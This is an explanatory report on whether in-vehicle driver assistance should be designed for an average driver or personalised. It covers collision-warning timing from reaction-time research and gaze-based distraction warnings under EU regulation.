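# Personalised versus average-driver design for in-vehicle assistance

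## What driver assistance assumes about the driver

Driver assistance systems are electronics that monitor the road, and in some newer cars the driver, and help with part of the driving while a person stays responsible for all of it. Some warn the driver and others act on the car. *Driver Assistance Technologies*, a public guide from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes both kinds. Forward collision warning compares the car's speed with the speed and distance of the vehicle ahead and sounds an alarm when the car gets too close, but does not brake. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes if the driver has not, or adds force if the driver is braking too gently. Lane departure warning alerts a drifting driver, while lane keeping assistance steers the car back. Voice assistants and on-screen advice belong with the warnings, because nothing happens to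 the car until the driver acts.

Much of this equipment targets distraction, which NHTSA's *Distracted Driving in 2024* (2026) defines as the diversion of attention from driving to another activity, such as texting, eating or adjusting the radio. By NHTSA's count, crashes involving a distracted driver killed 3,208 people in the United States in 2024, injured an estimated 315,000 more and accounted for 8% of fatal crashes. The count relies on police reports, and some report forms have no field for distraction, so NHTSA warns of under-reporting in some states and over-reporting in others. A separate estimate for 2019, which drew on observation of people in ordinary driving, found distraction in 29% of all crashes and attributed 10,546 deaths to it, so the true toll could be around three times the official one.

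### From sensor to response

Driver assistance systems use sensors to measure the gap to the car ahead, the position of the lane markings and sometimes the direction of the driver's gaze. Software uses these measurements to estimate whether the driver needs help. If so, the car intervenes with a tone, a spoken message, a tug on the steering wheel or braking. The driver may then brake, ignore or override the intervention, or switch the system off in the menu.

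Driver assistance software relies on an assumption about the driver when it judges when to act. Radar can measure the distance to a stopped lorry, but no sensor measures how long this particular driver will take to brake, so an engineer has to put in a guess. A warning depends heavily on that guess because it helps only if the driver brakes in response. Automatic braking can still slow the car before a crash when the driver does nothing, but its designers must also decide how long to wait for the driver before the car takes over.

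Donmez, Boyle and Lee (2003), in *Taxonomy of Mitigation Strategies for Driver Distraction*, ordered strategies from informing the driver to warning to intervening, and noted how each can go wrong. A driver who already knows the speed limit may find a display of it annoying. Frequent false alarms make drivers distrust the system. A driver who comes to rely on the collision alarm as the main way of detecting hazards, rather than as the intended backup, may take on more distracting tasks than before. This is an example of behavioural adaptation, in which people drive differently because they have assistance or expect it.

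Donmez and colleagues also separated help that the system starts from help that the driver asks for. A driver too distracted to notice the car's speed may also be too distracted to ask about it. Still, drivers do seem to like help they can ask for. *A Survey of Personalization for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Hasenjäger, Heckmann and Wersing, 2020) describes a simulator study of left turns onto a major road in which most drivers preferred a spoken co-driver, available on request, to information on a head-up display.

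### The average driver as a few numbers

Driver assistance systems represent the average driver as a few constants: a reaction time, a braking force, a limit on how long the eyes may leave the road, and a following distance. Average-driver design applies the same fixed values to every driver.

Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars their safety ratings, builds an assumed driver into its test track rules. Its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) uses a robot to press the brake pedal when testing collision warnings for a stationary car or motorcycle ahead. The robot waits 1.2 seconds after the alarm, to represent the driver's reaction time, and then brakes at roughly 4 metres per second squared, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop on dry tarmac. The test therefore models the driver with only two parameters, reaction time and braking strength, and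 a manufacturer that wants the points has a good reason to time its alarm for a driver who matches them.

Hasenjäger and colleagues, at a Honda research institute, found the same pattern in the research literature, where most driver models represented the average driver with fixed parameters that could not adapt to anyone else. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) repeats the finding five years later, but it relies on an earlier survey and adds no new count of systems. DeCastro, Gopinath and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Learning Latent Traits for Simulated Cooperative Driving Tasks* that existing lane and collision systems intervened in the same way for a teenage novice, who needs brief and repeated correction, and for an experienced driver who is impaired and needs much more. They went on to simulate four contrasting drivers, some receptive to help and some not.

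### Three ways to depart from the average

The simplest remedy is a setting that the driver picks. Adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, usually offers a short menu of time gaps. Donmez and colleagues use the term "warning tailoring" for the equivalent in alarms, where the driver adjusts the sensitivity or turns the alarm on before doing something distracting. Hasenjäger and colleagues say such settings give drivers a feeling of control, but that choosing takes attention and the menu can hold only a few options if drivers are to understand it without a manual. This approach also relies on drivers to judge their own weaknesses.

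Personalised design fits the parameters to lasting characteristics of one driver. Usually the car records how the person drives, estimates a model from the recordings and uses it in place of the standard constants. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tried this with an automatic speed function. Whenever the driver stepped in to go faster or slower, the algorithm moved its speed profile for that stretch of road towards the driver's chosen speed. Among 43 people in a driving simulator, satisfaction rose significantly and drivers intervened significantly less often. These gains in comfort were measured on one predefined route, and the effect on safety remains unknown.

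Learning of this kind also assumes that people want a car to drive the way they do. Hasenjäger and colleagues found little evidence for this and some against it. In one study they review, which simulated automated driving on real roads, both assertive and defensive drivers preferred to be driven defensively. In another, older people were less comfortable when the car reproduced their own driving style than when it used other styles.

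State-adaptive design responds to the driver's current condition, whoever is driving. Euro NCAP already allows the collision warning to come later than usual if a monitoring system classes the driver as attentive. For a distracted driver, the car must perform at least as well as the manufacturer predicted. If the monitoring fails or the driver turns it off, the warning must return to its normal setting in less than a second.

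Traits and states are harder to separate in data than in theory. A slow response may come from a slow driver or a tired one, and some learning systems track both at once. Hasenjäger and colleagues describe a collision warning that recalculates its thresholds as the person drives, so that they follow both differences between drivers and fluctuations within the same driver. A system can also err by relying on an old profile. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) points out that habits change and stored preferences become outdated, and proposes testing any system with a long memory against one that remembers only recent trips and one that remembers nothing.

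### The measures

Researchers compare these designs with a small stock of measures.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Glance duration | Time from the moment the gaze starts moving towards a target until it moves away |
| Brake reaction time | Time from a hazard, or an alarm, to the first touch of the brake pedal |
| Time headway | Seconds the car needs, at its current speed, to reach the point where the vehicle ahead is now |
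| Time to collision | Seconds until impact if neither vehicle changes speed |
| Lane position | Sideways distance from the lane's centre; its variation shows weaving |
| Speed | Average speed and its variation, or how near the car stays to the limit |
| Acceptance ratings | Questionnaire answers on whether a system is useful, pleasant or worth having |

The glance definition comes from the international standard ISO 15007, as cited in a European Commission report on distraction. Analysts also add up glances to get total eyes-off-road time, or measure the share of a minute that the gaze stays within 8 degrees of the road's centre. Some regulators set legal limits on glance duration.

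Headway and time to collision can indicate opposite levels of risk. A car following one second behind another at the same speed has no finite time to collision, because the gap is not closing, but its one-second headway leaves it hardly any room if the leader brakes.

Brake reaction time causes more trouble because sources measure it from different moments. The National Academies' *Human Factors Guidelines for Road Systems* (2025) measures it from when the hazard becomes visible. Teaching material from the University of Idaho measures it from when the driver recognises the hazard, and gives a range from under 1 second for an alert driver to 3.5 seconds for others. Euro NCAP's robot starts counting at the alarm, so its 1.2 seconds is not directly comparable with the 2.5 seconds that American road engineers use. The National Academies add that the 2.5 seconds "should not be viewed as a fixed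 human attribute", since glare, clutter, surprise, distraction and age all lengthen the time. The effect of age is uncertain, however. *Older Driver Perception-Reaction Time for Intersection Sight Distance and Object Detection* (Lerner, Huey and colleagues, 1995) reports an on-road experiment at stop-controlled junctions in which older drivers took no longer than younger ones.

Receptiveness is whether drivers act on a system's interventions, ignore them, override them or switch the system off. Acceptance ratings don't measure this because they record what drivers report about the system, and a driver can rate an alarm highly but still not brake when it sounds.

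### One alarm, three drivers

In a hypothetical case, Ana and Ben each approach a stationary queue at 72 km/h, or 20 metres per second. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, either car needs 50 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 2.5 seconds at its original speed. An engineer who assumes a reaction time of 1.2 seconds therefore sets the alarm to sound 3.7 seconds before the car would reach the queue at that speed.

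The alarm comes too early for Ana, who reacts in 0.7 seconds. She has seen the queue and was about to brake, and the alarm sounds half a second before she could have needed it. It is a nuisance warning, correct but of no use to her. The same alarm comes too late for Ben, who takes 2.0 seconds to react. When he touches the brake he has 34 metres left, and he hits the queue at about 41 km/h.

The designer can set one alarm time for everybody, set a personal one for each driver, or adjust it as the driver's attention changes. Which option leaves drivers less distracted, more willing to heed the alarm and less likely to crash, and how much does it slow them down?

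If a third driver, Carla, reacts in 0.9 seconds, the average of the three reaction times is 1.2 seconds, but none of the three drivers has that reaction time. Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, found the same thing on a large scale when he looked for average men among 4,063 US Air Force flying personnel. He used ten body measurements that matter for clothing and counted a man as average on each if he was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, a range that typically includes a quarter of the men or slightly more. Of the 1,055 men who were average in height, 302 also had an average chest, 28 were still average after five measurements, and none were average on all ten. Pettys-Baker, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *A Contemporary Investigation into Anthropometric Dimensions and Applications for Design*, repeated the exercise with a slightly wider range and found 3 average people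 among 6,068 in the military and none among 2,391 civilians.

Daniels measured men's bodies rather than their reflexes, and his result depends heavily on the number of measurements. A quarter of the men were average when judged on height alone. Similarly, a warning that depends only on reaction time may suit many drivers reasonably well. An average-driver design fits less well as the system also makes assumptions about glances, following distance and willingness to take advice.

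A fixed design can also be set to suit nearly everyone rather than the average person. Daniels's own example was a doorway. If it is cut to the average man's height, the taller half must stoop, but if it is high enough for a man of 6 feet 1 inch, 95% can walk through. Similarly, the American highway officials' association, in a design policy excerpted as AASHTO (1994), asks for a reaction time longer than the average and long enough for nearly all drivers. *Characteristics of Emerging Road and Trail Users and Their Safety* gives some of the evidence behind the 2.5-second value. Among 321 drivers who expected to brake, the mean reaction time was 0.66 seconds, but about one in ten took 1.5 seconds or more, and surprise added roughly another second.

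An alarm can come too early as well as too late, so the designer has to weigh both errors, whereas a doorway that is too high or a view of the road that is longer than necessary bothers nobody. Let $C(T, r)$ measure how bad an alarm timed for reaction time $T$ is for a driver whose reaction time is $r$. Designing for the average driver means choosing $T$ to minimise $C(T, \bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the mean reaction time. Doing best on average means choosing $T$ to minimise the mean of $C(T, r)$ over all drivers. These choices agree if $C$ is proportional to $(T - r)^2$, but in general they differ.

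Suppose an alarm for Ana, Ben and Carla gets 1 penalty point for each tenth of a second it sounds earlier than the driver needs, and 100 points for a crash. An alarm timed for 1.2 seconds gets 5 points for Ana, 3 for Carla and 100 for Ben, an average of 36 per driver. An alarm timed for Ben's 2.0 seconds gets 13 points for Ana, 11 for Carla and none for Ben, an average of 8. The better fixed alarm is therefore the one timed for Ben, the slowest of the three. However, this calculation leaves out the chance that Ana, warned 1.3 seconds too early every time, might switch the alarm off and have no warning when she looks away from the road.

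Personal alarms that match all three drivers exactly have zero loss. But if the car estimates Ben's reaction time at 1.7 seconds from a fortnight of alert driving, he still hits the queue on the day he needs 2.0 seconds. The loss is then 33 per driver, about four times that of the cautious alarm, which uses no information about him.

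## When to warn: a standard reaction time or the driver's own

The alarm that sounded too early for Ana and too late for Ben follows a rule called the Stop Distance Algorithm, which ISO, the international standards body, recognises for collision warnings. The rule takes the road the driver's car needs to stop, subtracts the road the car ahead would use if it braked too, and triggers the alarm when the gap is smaller than the result:

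$$D = VT + \frac{V^2}{2d} - \frac{L^2}{2d}$$

Here $D$ is the warning distance, $V$ the car's own speed and $L$ the speed of the car ahead. The designer assumes a reaction time $T$ and the same braking $d$ for both cars. The term $VT$ is the distance the car covers before the driver touches the brake. Ana and Ben's stationary queue is the case $L = 0$, and with the values assumed there, the alarm sounds 74 metres from the queue.

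In ordinary following, both cars travel at about the same speed, so the braking terms cancel and $D = VT$. The alarm then sounds whenever the headway drops below $T$ seconds, even if nobody is braking. With $T$ fixed at 1.5 seconds, a driver who usually follows at 1.2 seconds will keep hearing it on an uneventful drive. Panou (2018), in *Intelligent personalized ADAS warnings*, recorded how close ten drivers came each time they followed another car. Their average closest headways ranged from 0.25 to 1.40 seconds, so a 1.5-second alarm would have sounded for all ten.

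The table gives the distance at which the alarm sounds when both cars travel at the same speed.

| Assumed reaction time | At 80 km/h | At 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s | 18 m | 29 m |
| 0.967 s | 21 m | 35 m |
| 1.5 s | 33 m | 54 m |
| 1.8 s | 40 m | 65 m |

The 0.967 seconds is the average reaction time that researchers in Leeds measured for 45 drivers, in an experiment described below. Using it instead of 1.5 seconds delays the alarm by about 12 metres at 80 km/h and 19 metres at 130 km/h, which is more than a third of the warning distance in flowing traffic. The delay is a much smaller share of that distance when the car ahead has stopped. At 130 km/h, with $d$ at 5 metres per second squared, the alarm for a stationary car sounds at 185 metres with the standard value and 165 metres with the Leeds average. A personal reaction time therefore mostly changes the alarms in flowing traffic.

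Suppose the car has measured a driver's reaction time at 0.8 seconds, but the driver needs 1.8 seconds when distracted. At 130 km/h the distracted driver needs a gap of 65 metres. The personal alarm sounds at 29 metres, about 36 metres short, and the standard alarm at 54 metres, about 11 metres short. If the car ahead starts braking at 5 metres per second squared just as the alarm sounds, the distracted driver can still avoid a crash by braking harder than the formula assumes. That takes about 5.5 metres per second squared with the standard alarm and about 7 with the personal one, which is close to an emergency stop.

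### A simulator test of both alarms

Jamson, Lai and Carsten (2008), in *Potential benefits of an adaptive forward collision warning system*, compared a fixed and a personal $T$ in the Leeds driving simulator. Each of the 45 drivers first followed a car that kept one second ahead at 80 km/h and braked six times. The driver's personal $T$ was the mean time they took to move from lifting off the accelerator to pressing the brake. The fixed system used a $T$ of 1.5 seconds for everyone. Both systems set $d$ at 5 m/s².

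Everyone then drove 35 km of rural road three times, once with no alarm, once with the fixed alarm and once with the personal one, in an order that varied between drivers. They knew the study concerned an adaptive warning, but not which version they had. The researchers asked them to follow as closely as they felt comfortable, as if in a great hurry. The lead car braked six times on each drive. At the end, a parked vehicle pulled out seven seconds ahead while oncoming traffic blocked the other lane.

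The parked vehicle produced the clearest differences. The smallest headway during that event averaged 1.11 seconds with no alarm, 1.66 seconds with the fixed alarm and 1.45 seconds with the personal one. Both alarms gave significantly longer headways than no alarm. The personal alarm, which sounded later, left a smaller gap than the fixed one, as the formula predicts. The difference between the two alarms was not statistically significant, but this doesn't show they are equally safe, because 45 drivers may be too few to detect a difference of a fifth of a second.

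Drivers rated both the timing and the frequency of the personal alarm as closer to right than those of the fixed alarm. The two systems scored about the same on overall usefulness and satisfaction because only some drivers preferred the personal one. High sensation seekers, who score high on a questionnaire about wanting intense experiences and taking risks to get them, were more satisfied with the personal alarm and trusted it more. Drivers who reacted quickly also preferred it. Drivers who followed closely disliked both alarms more than other drivers did, but they accepted the personal one more readily than the fixed one and braked sooner with it. Low sensation seekers, drivers who kept a long gap and drivers who reacted slowly saw little difference.

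This is good evidence that some drivers prefer a later alarm, but weaker evidence for fitting alarms to individuals. Since the average personal setting was 0.967 seconds, the personalised alarm came later than the standard one for most of the sample, and the drivers who reacted fastest got the longest delay. Jamson and colleagues did not test a fixed alarm set at 0.967 seconds for everyone, which might have pleased the same people.

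The half of drivers who reacted faster in the calibration also did not brake significantly sooner for the parked vehicle than the slower half. If a measured reaction time doesn't predict how quickly the driver responds to a surprise later in the same session, it's hard to see why the alarm should depend on it.

Jamson and colleagues worried that a personal system might seem less safe than a fixed one, because a driver with a short reaction time gets a later warning and so has less time to brake. They also noted that the design relies on drivers continuing to react as quickly as the system has recorded. They answered that drivers will use an alarm they accept, whereas about a third of participants in a US road trial said they would have switched a fixed system off. That argument works for drivers who actually would switch a fixed alarm off. Other drivers would get less irritation from a personal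 alarm but also some loss of warning time.

### A fixed alarm closer to the average

Panou came closer to a fair comparison, on real roads but with only ten drivers. The test car used the same formula with the manufacturer's default $T$ of 1 second. The drivers' reaction times averaged 0.91 seconds, so the personal alarm was not simply a much later one. On a scale where 1 meant much too early, 3 about right and 5 much too late, the default scored 2.0 and the personal version 2.8. Average confidence in the system rose from 66% to 80%.

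The gains went mostly to drivers who reacted faster. Four people had reaction times between 0.99 and 1.09 seconds, almost the same as the default, and three of them gave both versions identical confidence scores. The largest gains came from drivers with reaction times of 0.73 and 0.88 seconds. This pattern would be expected if the fit matters, although at 80 km/h personalising the system moved the alarm by only about 6 metres for the faster of these two. The drivers also knew that the default system treated everyone alike, and they tried it before the personal one, so expectation and practice may account for part of the improvement.

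Panou also tried a second kind of personalisation, based on the driver's following habits instead of reaction time. The car averages the closest headway in each of at least ten following episodes and sounds the alarm when the headway falls below that average. The threshold always stays between 0.7 and 2 seconds. Three of the ten drivers habitually came closer than 0.7 seconds, one of them to 0.25, so their alarms used the 0.7-second minimum. Average confidence in this version was 84%. One driver, whose own figure was 0.61 seconds, rated the timing of the personal alarm as right and that of a common 1-second alarm as much too early. Yet the same driver had 100% confidence in the common alarm and 60% in the personal one.

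Matching the alarm to a driver's usual headway is easier than measuring reaction time, since the radar already records headway. But the driver's habit may not reflect what the driver needs, and a close follower, who has the least room for error, gets the latest alarm. *Driver adaptive collision warning system* (2005), a patent application, takes this approach further. It scores each driver from 0 (conservative) to 10 (aggressive) based on speed, acceleration and following distance, and times the warning to match. Its inventors wanted to replace a dashboard knob, because drivers misjudge their own style. They feared that drivers would disable the system if the alarm came too early, and that a late alarm would be useless and expose the maker to liability. Their scoring method, as described, has no equivalent of Panou's floor.

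### What a measured reaction time leaves out

Both experiments measured people who were ready to brake. Jamson's drivers saw the lead car brake about every two kilometres, and Panou's were told to brake as soon as a red light came on by the mirror or a rumble-strip noise sounded. In *Human Factors*, a chapter on driver performance for traffic engineers, Koppa used results from sixteen braking studies to estimate a median reaction time of 0.53 seconds for drivers who expected a signal and 1.18 seconds for drivers who were surprised by it. That 0.65-second difference is almost twice the spread between the fastest and slowest of Panou's ten drivers.

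Reaction time also depends on light. *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles* (2025) cites an earlier study in which the median response was 1.38 seconds by day and 1.63 by night, with night-time responses ranging from 1.07 to 2.88 seconds. A car that learned a driver's reaction time on daylight summer commutes would warn the same driver too late on dark December ones.

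Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016), in *A farewell to brake reaction times?*, doubted that reaction time is a useful quantity for emergencies. They analysed recordings of 116 real rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes and estimated when each driver began to brake. Urgency predicted this best, measured by how fast the vehicle ahead was growing in the driver's view relative to its size there. Drivers typically started braking less than a second after urgency passed a certain level, and sooner in more urgent situations. On this account, a "slow" driver in an ordinary reaction-time test may have started from a less urgent position. Engström, Liu and colleagues, in *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts*, make a similar objection and add that many real conflicts have no clear moment from which to measure reaction time.

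These findings are about braking in response to the hazard, but alarm designers need to know how fast drivers respond to the alarm. An alarm can shorten the delay by prompting a driver to look up. Even so, a figure from six rehearsed stops is unlikely to hold in every situation.

### Using the whole distribution

Jamson's personal setting was the driver's mean reaction time, but a driver takes longer than the mean on a large share of occasions. A designer can instead use the whole range of a driver's reaction times. *A New Approach to Customization of Collision Warning Systems to Individual Drivers* (Rakhshan, Ray and Pishro-Nik, 2014) proposed setting the alarm near the slow end of that range, so that the driver would need more time than the alarm allows in only 1% of cases.

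They modelled reaction times with a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. This gives a long tail of slow responses and rules out negative ones. If the logarithm has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the threshold that covers 99% of responses is

$$T_{99} = e^{\mu + 2.33\sigma}$$

For surprised drivers in general, Koppa's figures are $\mu = 0.17$ and $\sigma = 0.44$, which makes $T_{99}$ about 3.3 seconds, or a gap of 119 metres at 130 km/h. Half of Jamson's drivers normally followed at less than 1.85 seconds, so an alarm timed to be safe for nearly everyone would sound almost constantly for them.

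One driver's reaction times vary less than the whole population's, so a personal threshold can be much lower for the same 1% risk. Suppose a driver has a median reaction time of 0.8 seconds and a $\sigma$ of 0.2. The 99% threshold is then about 1.3 seconds. That is half a second above the median, which gives some protection when the driver reacts more slowly than usual, and it is still below the standard 1.5 seconds.

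Rakhshan and colleagues also estimated how many alarms would be unnecessary because the driver would have reacted in time anyway. They call these false alarms, though in this report's terms they are nuisance warnings. Assuming that the time available to react is equally likely to take any value up to the threshold, they found that about 61% of alarms at the population threshold are unnecessary, against about 36% for the illustrative driver on a personal one. This fits their simulation, in which personal thresholds cut unnecessary alarms by more than 40%. They also point out that a common threshold gives some drivers a larger share of unnecessary alarms than others. At 3.3 seconds, about three quarters of the alarms would be unnecessary for a driver with a median reaction time of 0.8 seconds, but about half for one with a median of 1.6 seconds.

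To use this the car has to learn the distribution, and there is a difficulty. Drivers with plenty of room often choose to brake late, so the recorded time is longer than the time they needed. Jamson and colleagues thought that a car could easily collect reaction times from its own radar. Panou considered it difficult without a separate trial for each driver. The solution that Rakhshan and colleagues offer is to model the delay. For each braking event, the car records the headway $t$ at the moment the car ahead brakes or a traffic light turns yellow, and fits

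$$\ln(\text{reaction time}) = (\beta_0 + \gamma_0) + (\beta_1 + \gamma_1)t + (\beta_2 + \gamma_2)t^2 + \text{error}$$

The $\beta$ values describe the average driver, and researchers would estimate them beforehand in a simulator. The $\gamma$ values describe how this driver differs from the average. The car then uses the prediction for a headway of 1.5 seconds, which the researchers judged too short for anyone to delay on purpose. With no data on a new driver, every $\gamma$ is zero and the system uses the prediction for the average driver. As data come in, the estimate shifts towards the individual. *Tuning Collision Warning Algorithms to Individual Drivers* (2014), a companion paper, reports that in simulation five observations of the right kind gave a very good estimate and fifty a nearly perfect one.

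These results come from simulated drivers whose reaction times were generated to follow the model. Rakhshan and colleagues say they had not yet checked the model on repeated measurements of real people. They also found that as errors in the estimate grow, the personal system's advantage shrinks until it performs like the population one. Real errors could be large if, as Markkula and colleagues suggest, urgency matters more than who is driving.

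### Early alarms, late alarms and trust

Other simulator work contradicts the impression so far that later alarms are needed to keep drivers satisfied. In Abe and Richardson's *The effect of alarm timing on driver behaviour*, drivers responded to an imminent collision soonest with an early alarm, and trusted late alarms less than early or middle ones. *Alarm timing, trust and driver expectation for forward collision warning systems* (Abe and Richardson, 2005) tested three speeds and two headways and found that drivers expect the alarm before they brake. Trust fell substantially when the alarm came after they had braked. Trust depended more on how promptly the alarm came than on how much it improved their braking.

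This is a problem for personal timing, because an alarm set to a driver's exact reaction time sounds at the last moment it can still work, and an attentive driver will often have braked already. Yet Jamson's sensation seekers trusted the personal alarm more. The most likely explanation is that Jamson's drivers followed closely for long stretches and could set off the alarm when nothing was happening, while Abe and Richardson asked about alarms in imminent collisions. A designer could use the personal value in steady following and an earlier alarm once the car ahead brakes hard, though neither team tested that.

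Trust also has a downside. In *The influence of alarm timing on driver response to collision warning systems*, Abe and Richardson (2006) made the alarm malfunction. Drivers used to early alarms tended to respond to a false one, and they reacted late in a critical situation when the alarm failed to sound. Drivers used to late alarms were reluctant to respond to a false one and were unaffected by a missing one. Drivers who trusted the system more also tended to brake later. Late alarms may therefore protect drivers from over-reliance but help them less when the system works.

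The timing of a warning may also matter less than whether there is a hazard. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, showed dashcam clips to 46 young drivers, who had to spot the hazard. Beeps sped them up whether they came half a second before the hazard appeared or a tenth of a second after, and earlier beeps helped more. In a second experiment, with 48 other drivers, half the clips contained no hazard and some beeps were false. The benefit disappeared, even in the group for whom the beep was right 80% of the time. Participants were watching a screen with nothing else to do, so a distracted driver might still gain from an unreliable alarm. But the result is a reason for caution about Jamson's experiment, where the simulated radar never made a mistake. Personal timing can remove warnings that a driver didn't need, but not false ones triggered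 by a roadside sign.

### Personal timing in recent systems

Much of the recent work adapts the alarm to something other than the driver. *Optimizing Collision Warnings* (2026) proposes timing the alarm by how quickly and hard the car can brake, which fits $d$ to the car and leaves $T$ unchanged. *Hierarchical Spatio-Temporal Attention Network with Adaptive Risk-Aware Decision for Forward Collision Warning* (2025) describes a system that adjusts its threshold to recent risk on the road. The system gave at least 1.8 seconds of warning in 95% of dangerous situations, which its developers judged sufficient because the average driver reacts in 1.5 seconds. By Koppa's figures, about one surprised driver in six needs longer than 1.8 seconds just to reach the brake.

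Work on trucks has come closer to fitting the warning to the driver. Bao and Wang (2024), in *Optimization of Forward Collision Warning Algorithm Considering Truck Driver Response Behavior Characteristics*, sorted drivers' responses into braking before the alarm, braking after it and not responding. Drivers tended to brake before the alarm at gaps over 19 metres and to not respond at short gaps. Bao and Wang fitted the reaction and braking parts of the warning distance separately, and reported a false alarm rate of 1.73%. However, the groups describe responses in particular situations, so the same driver could fall into all three in one day.

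*A-TTC*, another truck system, uses video of the driver's face and the road, together with the vehicle's motion, to class behaviour as distracted, normal or harsh. It then predicts a reaction time and a braking distance for that moment and sets the alarm accordingly. The paper calls the system personalised, but much of what it tracks is the driver's current state, so it is partly a state-adaptive design. On 3,519 recorded alarms from 569 trucks, nuisance warnings made up 13.74% and the system kept 89.25% of the alarms for real threats, so it would have silenced roughly one in nine alarms that drivers needed. The recordings contain only events in which the trucks' existing system had already sounded an alarm, so they can't show how drivers would have reacted to an alarm at a different time.

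## When a look away counts as distraction: fixed limits and personal baselines

Alarms that depend on the driver's attention, like the truck system *A-TTC*, have to measure it. Cars usually do this with a small camera near the instrument panel, the mirror or the windscreen pillar. Software finds the driver's head and eyes in each frame and estimates which way they point. It compares that direction with a map of the cabin to determine whether the driver is looking at the road, a mirror or the screen. The system then applies a timing rule to classify the driver as distracted or attentive, usually based on how long the gaze stays off the road.

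The system assesses attention only from where the driver is looking. It therefore counts a driver who looks straight ahead while mentally rehearsing an argument as attentive, and may count one who looks sideways at a cyclist about to pull out as distracted.

### A buffer that drains and refills

Kircher, Ahlstrom and Kircher's *Comparison of Two Eye-Gaze Based Real-Time Driver Distraction Detection Algorithms* describes a rule called AttenD and a road test of it in Sweden. AttenD gives the driver a two-second buffer, which drains while the driver looks away from the road. When the driver looks back, the buffer holds steady for 0.1 seconds to give the eyes and mind time to readjust, then refills to a maximum of two seconds. "The road" means what the driver can see through the windows within a 90-degree circle ahead. Drivers also need to check the mirrors and speedometer, so the buffer starts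 to drain only after the driver has looked at either for a full second.

When the buffer reaches zero, the software counts the driver as distracted. The car then gives a warning, provided it is travelling faster than 50 km/h and the driver is not indicating, braking or steering sharply.

Suppose a driver at 100 km/h is typing an address into the car's screen, and the buffer refills as fast as it drains.

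| Driver looks at | Duration | Buffer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Long enough to fill the buffer | 2.0 s |
| Screen | 1.2 s | 0.8 s |
| Road | 0.6 s | 1.3 s |
| Screen | 1.0 s | 0.3 s |
| Road | 0.4 s | 0.6 s |
| Screen | 0.6 s | 0 s: warning |

The warning comes 3.8 seconds after the driver first looked at the screen. No glance lasted longer than 1.2 seconds, but the glances totalled 2.8 seconds, during which the car covered 78 metres. A rule that allowed 3.5 seconds per glance would not have triggered a warning.

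In the road test, seven people each drove the car for about ten days with the warnings silent. For the next three weeks, the seat vibrated whenever AttenD triggered a warning. Kircher and colleagues checked AttenD's assessments against a different measure, the share of time the driver's gaze stays near the centre of the road. This share was about 70% when the buffer had stayed full, but was already down to about 40% ten seconds before a warning, so the two measures broadly agreed.

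The vibration warnings had no visible effect on how quickly drivers looked back at the road. Seven drivers were too few for statistical tests. Kircher and colleagues thought that a vibrating seat might be a poor prompt to look up, or that the averages might not show a reduction in the longest glances.

The number of warnings varied widely between drivers, with a mean of 564 and a standard deviation of 544. The distances they drove varied proportionately less. Some drivers may have looked away far more than others, or the tracker may have followed some faces less accurately. A car that adjusts to its driver would need to distinguish these cases, because only the drivers who look away too often need the warnings.

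### One allowance for every driver in Europe

European law times single long glances, a simpler rule than AttenD's. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires manufacturers to fit a distraction warning to cars, vans, lorries and buses. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023), which sets out the details, applies the requirement to newly approved models from 7 July 2024 and to all new vehicles from 7 July 2026. The numerical limits are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023).

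| Speed | Longest gaze before a warning | Longest gaze in difficult conditions | Distance covered in the normal limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h to just under 50 km/h | 6 s | 7.5 s | 33 m at 20 km/h, 82 m at 49 km/h |
| 50 km/h and above | 3.5 s | 5 s | 49 m at 50 km/h, 126 m at 130 km/h |

Difficult conditions are those in which something about the driver, the car or the surroundings affects the system, within limits the manufacturer has declared. Because the warning limit drops at 50 km/h, a driver at 49 km/h can travel 82 metres while looking at a phone in their lap before the car has to warn them, compared with only 49 metres at 50 km/h.

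These limits apply to a zone that starts 30 degrees below the driver's eye level and includes the lap, the footwell and, depending on the car's layout, the central screen. They don't apply to the windows, a 10-degree margin around them, or anything more than 55 degrees to either side, unless the manufacturer chooses to include part of those areas. A driver could therefore look at a phone held up against the windscreen, or turn to talk to a child in the back, without triggering a compulsory warning.

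The European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads, objected to a draft of the rule in a letter to the Commission (ETSC, 2023). It cited research linking glances of more than two seconds away from the windscreen to a doubled risk of collision. It called the six-second allowance incomprehensible, because cars below 50 km/h are often in towns, among pedestrians and cyclists. The Commission kept the allowance in the final text. It has said it will adopt further requirements by July 2027, covering repeated short glances, mental distraction and movements such as looking to the rear.

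These legal limits follow average-driver design, because they don't depend on the driver's age, experience or reaction time, or on how well they normally watch the road. The Commission gave the "wide variety of drivers' characteristics" as one reason to keep the requirements "realistic and attainable", along with varied seating positions and immature technology. It therefore set one generous limit for everybody, like Daniels's doorway, but a generous glance limit also lets some dangerous glances go without a warning.

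The official test also needs only one driver, who by default wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no facial hair. The driver's eyes must be within 10 cm of a standard point front to back and within 5 cm of it vertically. Manufacturers must also submit evidence from repeated tests with people who represent the driving population.

Drivers must be able to switch off either the warning or the whole system, depending on which option the manufacturer offers. Whichever they switch off comes back on every time they start the car. The car may also suspend it while an assisted-driving system with its own driver monitoring is active.

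The same approach may spread beyond Europe. In March 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation based on the European one, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025).

### Whether the car may remember its driver

To carry a personal baseline from one trip to the next, a car has to recognise the driver and store information about them, and European law restricts both.

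The European Commission requires that the distraction warning (ADDW) system "shall function without relying on biometric personal data of any vehicle occupants". The camera may film the driver's face, but the requirement "forbids the identification of the person by the ADDW system". Article 6(3) of the European Union regulation also bars the system from retaining more data than its purpose requires. The data must never be available to third parties and "shall be immediately deleted after processing".

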